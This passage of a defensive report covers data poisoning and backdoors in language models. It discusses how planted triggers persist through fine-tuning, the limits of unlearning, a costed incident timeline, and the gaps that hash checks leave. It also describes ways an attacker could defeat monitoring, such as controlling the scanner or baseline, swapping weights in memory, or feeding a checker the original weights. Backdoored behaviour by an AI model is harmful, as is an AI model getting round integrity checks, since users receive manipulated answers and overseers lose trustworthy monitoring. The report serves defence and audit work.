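In the running example, the model trains on 520 clean shards after shard 480. These hold about 135 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the experiment covered in 3,000 steps. The backdoor might be much weaker after that much clean training, but the experiment is too short to show whether it would be harmless.

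Fine-tuning gave more encouraging results. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to almost zero. They also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 100 such examples reduced its success in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%.

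But those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't write examples against it. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training, particularly in larger models. The malicious-command backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted appeared at close to full strength only after clean fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't assume the usual training after pretraining will remove the poison.

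### Whether unlearning works

Machine unlearning means changing a finished model to remove the effect of particular training examples without retraining it. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical unlearning methods on various types of poisoning. They found that the methods failed to remove the effects of the poisoning and concluded that they "currently provide limited benefit over retraining".

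*MUBox* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for a small image classifier, even though the experiments assumed that the developer had already identified the poisoned data. The results varied widely with the attack and its settings. One method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy when the number of mislabelled images to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

Results are better when the developer knows the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words, in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts, left those texts otherwise unchanged, and trained the model to continue as if the trigger weren't there. Twenty training steps were enough to suppress the backdoor. The same amount of training on text without the trigger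 had no effect.

Removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. But backdoors that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" mostly survived the removal of other types. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant and then remove harmless backdoors, in the hope of also removing an attacker's.

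*BackFlush* (2026) reports that a method of this kind reduced attack success to about 1% for several types of trigger. The surviving "BOB" and "ALICE" backdoors are a reason not to rely on it when the trigger is unknown, because a developer couldn't tell whether the attacker's backdoor had survived.

The preserved copy of shard 480 makes this problem much easier, because the poisoned documents reveal the trigger. The developer can train the model to ignore the trigger and then test whether the trigger still works. But the attacker may have planted several triggers, or used a family of them, such as file paths containing a company's name. Unlearning is best used as a temporary repair while the developer retrains the model.

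### One incident, discovered early and late

The timeline of the running example now allows a comparison of two outcomes. In both, an attacker replaces 250 documents in shard 480 on 10 March to plant the gibberish backdoor, and the developer has a signed baseline. In the first case, a daily scan compares the data with the baseline. In the second, nobody does so until users complain on 30 September. The other assumptions are invented:

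- Training starts on 1 April and takes 40 days on 15 graphics processors, at $3 an hour for each processor.
- The developer keeps a checkpoint from every midnight.
- After an early discovery, staff restore the shard in a day and close the attacker's access in two weeks.
- After the complaints, staff need a week to trace the problem to shard 480, and then withdraw the model.
- Fine-tuning and testing a replacement takes 30 days.
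- The model has 100,000 users, who each send ten requests a day, and one request in a million contains the trigger.

| | Found by daily scan | Found from user reports |
|---|---|---|
| Date the developer finds the altered shard | 11 March | 7 October |
| Delay or time without the model | None | 51 days |
| Pretraining repeated | None | 21 of 40 days |
| Cost of repeated pretraining | None | About $23,000 |
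| Users exposed | None | 100,000 over 84 days |
| Gibberish answers | None | About 84 |

In the first case, staff finish on 25 March, a week before training starts. They still have to investigate a break-in, but the model is released on time.

In the second case, tracing could easily take longer than a week, because poisoned data is only one possible cause. Zheng, Wang and colleagues report in *SDCs in the Wild* that faulty graphics processors can silently corrupt the training of language models, and that engineers often can't distinguish these faults from software problems. The baseline lets the developer quickly determine whether poisoned data is the cause. A scan finds shard 480 in about 17 minutes, and the developer can then try the trigger from the altered documents on the model.

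The developer then returns to the checkpoint from the start of 20 April, a few hours before training read shard 480, and repeats the last 21 days. The replacement is ready on 27 November. Without that checkpoint, the developer would have to repeat all 40 days, which would cost about $43,000 and delay the replacement until 16 December. The cost is low because the model is small by current standards. For a model that needed a thousand times as much computing, repeating the 21 days would cost about $23 million.

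The developer could try to bring the old model back sooner by blocking requests that contain the trigger and training the model to ignore it. Twenty training steps of the size that Bouger and colleagues used would take about 19 minutes on these processors. This approach might be acceptable for a backdoor that produces gibberish, but it would be reckless for one that runs an attacker's commands.

The late discovery also makes it harder to find the attacker, because 90-day access logs no longer cover 10 March. Before starting the new run, the developer would have to replace every credential that could write to the data, because the attacker might have used any of them.

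## What matching hashes cannot show, and how to judge the safeguard

If a scan reports that all 1,000 shards match, the developer learns that the scanner read the same bytes whose hashes somebody recorded earlier. With SHA-256, an altered shard has about a one in 10^77 chance of matching the original hash by accident, and nobody knows how to make such a shard on purpose. If somebody signed the root, the developer can also tell whose key was used to approve the data.

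A matching hash doesn't show whether the recorded data was harmless or what later programs did with it. It also means nothing if the attacker controls the scanner or the baseline. An attacker can therefore poison a model in several ways without causing a mismatch, and each needs a different control.

### Poison that was in the data before the baseline

Suppose the 250 poisoned documents were already on a public website when the crawler visited it. The packing program puts them into shards, and the developer signs the root. Every later scan matches because the shards have not changed since the developer signed the root.

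The main control is to inspect and filter the data before accepting it, but filters miss poison written in ordinary prose. The NSA and its partners suggest several additions, including keeping an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. This is less suitable for text, because a developer who kept only widely copied documents would throw away most original writing.

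Another suggestion is to train several models on separate sets of shards and let them vote. If five models each learn from 200 shards, an edit to shard 480 affects only one of them, and the other four outvote it. But each model learns from only a fifth of the data, and answering a request takes five times the computation. Voting also offers little protection against poison from the public web. If the developer shuffles the documents before dividing them, an attacker who publishes 1,250 poisoned documents can expect about 250 to reach each model.

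The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. This advice is doubtful for backdoors, because in experiments that Souly and colleagues published later the same year, extra clean data barely changed the number of poisoned documents needed to create one.

The agencies say data buyers should strongly consider requiring dataset vendors to formally certify that their systems contain no known compromised data. A vendor that has never checked for poisoned data can truthfully sign this, because it covers only compromised data the vendor knows about. A buyer should also ask which tests the vendor ran and what they found.

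### An authorised person who signs a bad change

A dishonest annotator can submit 500 label edits, five of them malicious, with a valid change record. The monitoring program finds the record, confirms that both hashes are correct, and accepts the new file.

The control is to involve a second person. For the datasets and settings that shape a model after pretraining, OWASP recommends that different people write, review and deploy each change. However, reviewers seldom read everything. A reviewer who checks 50 of the 500 edits at random has a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five bad ones, and still has to recognise it as bad. To have a 99% chance of seeing one, the reviewer would have to read about 300 edits. The developer could instead have a second annotator label the same items without seeing the first annotator's answers, but this doubles the cost of labelling.

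The signature is still useful afterwards. Once someone discovers one bad edit, the developer can find every other change that the same person signed.

### An attacker who controls the baseline or the monitor

An attacker who controls the scanner or can write to the baseline can make every scan report a match. Besides keeping the accounts separate, the developer can have a second program check the data independently. Verification on read can serve as this second check if the training program fetches the signed root itself instead of relying on the scanner's report.

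Separation tends to weaken over time. For example, an administrator may get access to the baseline account during an outage and keep it for years. The same people may also maintain the servers that run both checking programs, and someone who controls a server's hardware may be able to take over its software.

NVIDIA describes a test in which a team took over a server's management controller, a small computer that lets administrators repair the server remotely. The team then got into the server's operating system without any user's password. Secure Boot, which prevents a machine from starting unapproved system software, was not enabled. Even if it had been, the team could have used the controller to turn it off, unless a password protected the server's settings. The list of people who can interfere with the monitoring should therefore include those who manage its hardware.

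### Altered processing code

The program that prepares a shard for the model can change it in memory after the shard passes its check. An attacker who edits that program could make it insert a poisoned passage into one document in 620,000, or 250 across the whole corpus, without changing the stored data.

Here the developer needs to check the code as well as the data. OWASP recommends signing source code and using automated tools to audit the packages it depends on. But a signature can't show that the code is harmless, and attackers can gain access through the auditing tools, as they did through Trivy in the attack on LiteLLM.

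There may also be no approved version to compare against. Chuvakin notes that AI training is often a series of improvised steps that nobody records in one place.

### Altered weights and firmware

An attacker can also change the finished model without touching the data or code. OWASP advises recording a checksum of the approved weights after training and checking the weights against it before each deployment and update. In *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Markovic (2026) reports guidance that organisations should verify the origin of models from elsewhere before testing them. Otherwise they may spend weeks testing an altered copy.

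These checks cover the stored file, but a model runs from a copy in memory. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents a demonstration with NVIDIA of how an attacker could change that copy. According to the research report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), a component with enough privileges can alter the weights after normal verification has finished, a weakness Eclypsium calls an "integrity gap".

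*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two demonstrations. In one, researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attacks took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of them. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes a less noticeable possibility from the same research, that a coding model could start choosing unsafe software packages. The easiest target is the host machine that runs the model.

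The attacker first needs deep control of that machine, and these were demonstrations rather than known attacks. Eclypsium sells protection for this kind of hardware, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger, but two independent hardware security experts reportedly endorsed the findings.

NVIDIA replied that strong memory access protections block this route. Such protections have had weaknesses. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an attack that defeated error-correcting memory, which is meant to repair flipped bits, and then took full control of the host computer. The attack affected workstation cards, which use different memory from the processors that train the largest models.

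The developer could read the weights back from memory and hash them again. A 13-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes 26 gigabytes, which one processor core can hash in about 14 seconds. But an attacker who controls the host can give the checking program the original weights while the model runs on the altered ones. Only hardware that the host can't control, such as a trusted execution environment, could make the check reliable.

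Attackers don't always need to reach the hardware. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), researchers used a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw software, since fixed, to reach Ollama, a program that runs models, and make a lasting change to a model's behaviour. If an operator checks the training data for the cause of such misbehaviour, every hash will match, and investigators can then turn to the model and the machines it runs on.

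### Whether hashing deserves priority

The argument against investing heavily in hashing is that most poisoning probably enters through public content that developers collect in good faith. Anyone can publish 250 web pages without stealing a password. The NSA and its partners describe the two known attacks on web-scale datasets, one using expired domains and the other timed Wikipedia edits, as reasonably straightforward. By contrast, there is no publicly confirmed case of a production model learning from altered stored data. On this view, an engineer would do more good by spending six months improving the filters than building hash trees.

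Nobody has counted how often poison gets in by each route, so "most" is a judgement about which route is easiest. The balance between routes also depends on the data. Anyone can publish a page that can end up in a web corpus, but outsiders can't add to a vendor's private questions and answers, so tampering by insiders and intruders makes up a larger share of the risk there. Even with web data, someone who publishes a poisoned page can't be sure that the crawler will collect it or that the filters will keep it. An intruder who edits the finished shards avoids both uncertainties.

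Hashing is cheap, but staff time costs far more. At the read price given earlier and an assumed five cents an hour for a processor core, scanning the terabyte every day costs about $20 a year. If each of the 15 alarms expected per year takes half a day to investigate, at $800 a day, investigations cost about $6,000 a year. Twenty days of setup work would add $16,000 in the first year.

In the running example, the late discovery cost about $23,000 in repeated training and left users without the model for 51 days. If the service earned $100,000 a month, the total loss would be about $193,000. The yearly $6,000 would pay for itself if the chance of such an incident were above about 3% a year. A small developer's true risk may be lower. For a model that cost a thousand times as much to train, the break-even chance would fall below 0.03%.

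The calculation leaves out accidents, which are far more common than attacks and which the same scans detect, so even a small developer should have one hash per shard, a signed root, a daily scan and verification on read. These measures almost entirely prevent a model from learning from data that someone altered without authorization after the baseline. They also protect the work spent on filtering, because a filter's result applies only to the bytes it examined. Unless a customer or regulator requires them, more elaborate systems such as blockchains or zero-knowledge proofs can wait until the developer has good filters.

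### Testing the monitoring itself

A monitoring system that has reported no mismatches for a year may be working well or may have stopped working months ago. Four tests can distinguish these cases.

The first is to make harmless changes and time the alarm. An authorised tester copies part of the store to a location with the same monitoring and its own signed manifest, which no real training run can read. The tester changes files at random times without warning the staff on duty. The clock stops when a person acknowledges the alarm, since an email that nobody reads protects nothing. The changes should include:

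- flipping one byte without changing the file's size
- adding a file that isn't in the manifest
- deleting a file
- restoring an older version with a valid signature
- editing a file while write messages are switched off

Next, the tester lists everyone who can write to the data and everyone who can write to the baseline, including people who could grant themselves access or reset somebody else's password. No name should be on both lists. The tester should also log in with a few of the data accounts and try to write to the baseline, because a permission list can be out of date.

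Verification on read needs its own test. The tester starts a short training run on a copy of the data with one altered record and confirms that the run stops before the record reaches the model. Repeating the test without the manifest is also worthwhile, because some programs skip a check when they can't find the file it requires.

Finally, someone outside the training team picks a released model and asks the team to trace it to its data root. The team has to produce the signed root, show from the logs that training read that version, and recompute the root from the stored data. It fails the test if it has to reconstruct this information from memory. Chuvakin advises recording the information when the model is made, in a form that reveals later changes.

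The table shows hypothetical results for two developers. Both agreed beforehand that every change must raise an alarm within 48 hours and that tracing a model must take at most one working day.

| Test | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless changes detected | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Longest time to a detected alarm | 22 hours | 9 days |
| People and programs able to write to both data and baseline | 0 | 1 |
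| Altered records that reached the model | 0 | 1 |
| Time to trace a released model | 40 minutes | Impossible |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Developer B detected 85% of the changes. The three it missed were all added files, because the scanner checked only files listed in the manifest. The nine-day delay occurred because alarms went to one engineer, who was on holiday. One storage administrator still had emergency access to the baseline. The training program detected the altered record but only logged a warning and continued running. The released model's settings named its dataset only as "latest".

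Developer A's monitor caught 20 out of 20 changes, but if misses happened at random, a monitor that overlooked 14% of changes would still have a 5% chance of doing the same. To rule out a miss rate of 5% with the same confidence, the tester would need 59 successes in a row, which is practical only with an automated test. The 22-hour delay is also too long to stop a change made just before training. Verification on read has to catch those changes, so Developer A should retest it whenever someone changes the training program.

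### What official texts require and recommend

The joint guidance from the NSA and its partners is unusually specific, but it is advisory. So are MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST also maintains a general catalogue of security controls, which includes SC-28. In 2025 it began adapting that catalogue to AI through overlays, which are sets of controls selected for a particular kind of system. ETSI, a European standards body, has published a baseline standard for AI security. Of the texts discussed here, only Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will bind private companies directly.

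| Text | Status | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance | Advice | Hashes, signed revisions, stopping training after a failed check |
| MITRE ATLAS | Advice | Checksums for AI files, access limits, cleaning of training data |
| NIST taxonomy | Advice | Published hashes for data downloaded from the web |
| NIST control catalogue | Binding on US federal agencies | Tools that detect unauthorised changes to information |
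| ETSI baseline | Voluntary standard | Records of where public training data came from, hashes for shared model components |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, not yet applicable | Measures against data poisoning, where appropriate |

A voluntary text can become binding through a contract, for example if a customer requires its suppliers to follow the ETSI standard.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or pre-trained components. This passage doesn't require hashes or any other particular technique, but a developer that kept no baseline would find it hard to explain how it detects changes to stored data.

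The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, delayed it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives 27 July as the date the regulation took effect, six days before the old deadline. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

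Developers also lack the technical standards that would spell out what Article 15 means in practice. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

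The amendment did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. Article 55, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines separately, requires adequate cybersecurity for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The 13-billion-parameter model in the running example would need about 2 × 10^22, one five-hundredth of the threshold, so its developer probably would not have this duty.

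A security certificate may not cover training data. OWASP points out that ISO 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, doesn't explicitly cover the environment in which developers build models. Someone assessing a certified company should ask whether its list of protected assets includes the training, test and validation data.

### What AI developers disclose

Developers publish little about how they check their own stored training data. One of the clearer statements comes from an article by Chuvakin, who works at Google and writes that systems for storing, changing and retrieving datasets are "required at Google for AI". The article does not specify how often Google checks its data, how quickly an alarm reaches someone, or whether a mismatch stops a training run.

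Other disclosures concern models or particular incidents. Model signatures on NVIDIA's hub and Kaggle let users confirm that a downloaded model is the one its publisher signed, but not that the model's training data was intact. Hugging Face's disclosure about its July break-in covers that incident but not the company's routine checks.

Developers have good reason to keep their scan times secret, but they could safely publish the date of their last test, the longest time it took to raise an alarm, and whether training stopped on a mismatch. They could also publish the data root of each released model. Outsiders couldn't check the data from the root alone, but a developer couldn't substitute a different dataset in a later investigation without someone noticing.
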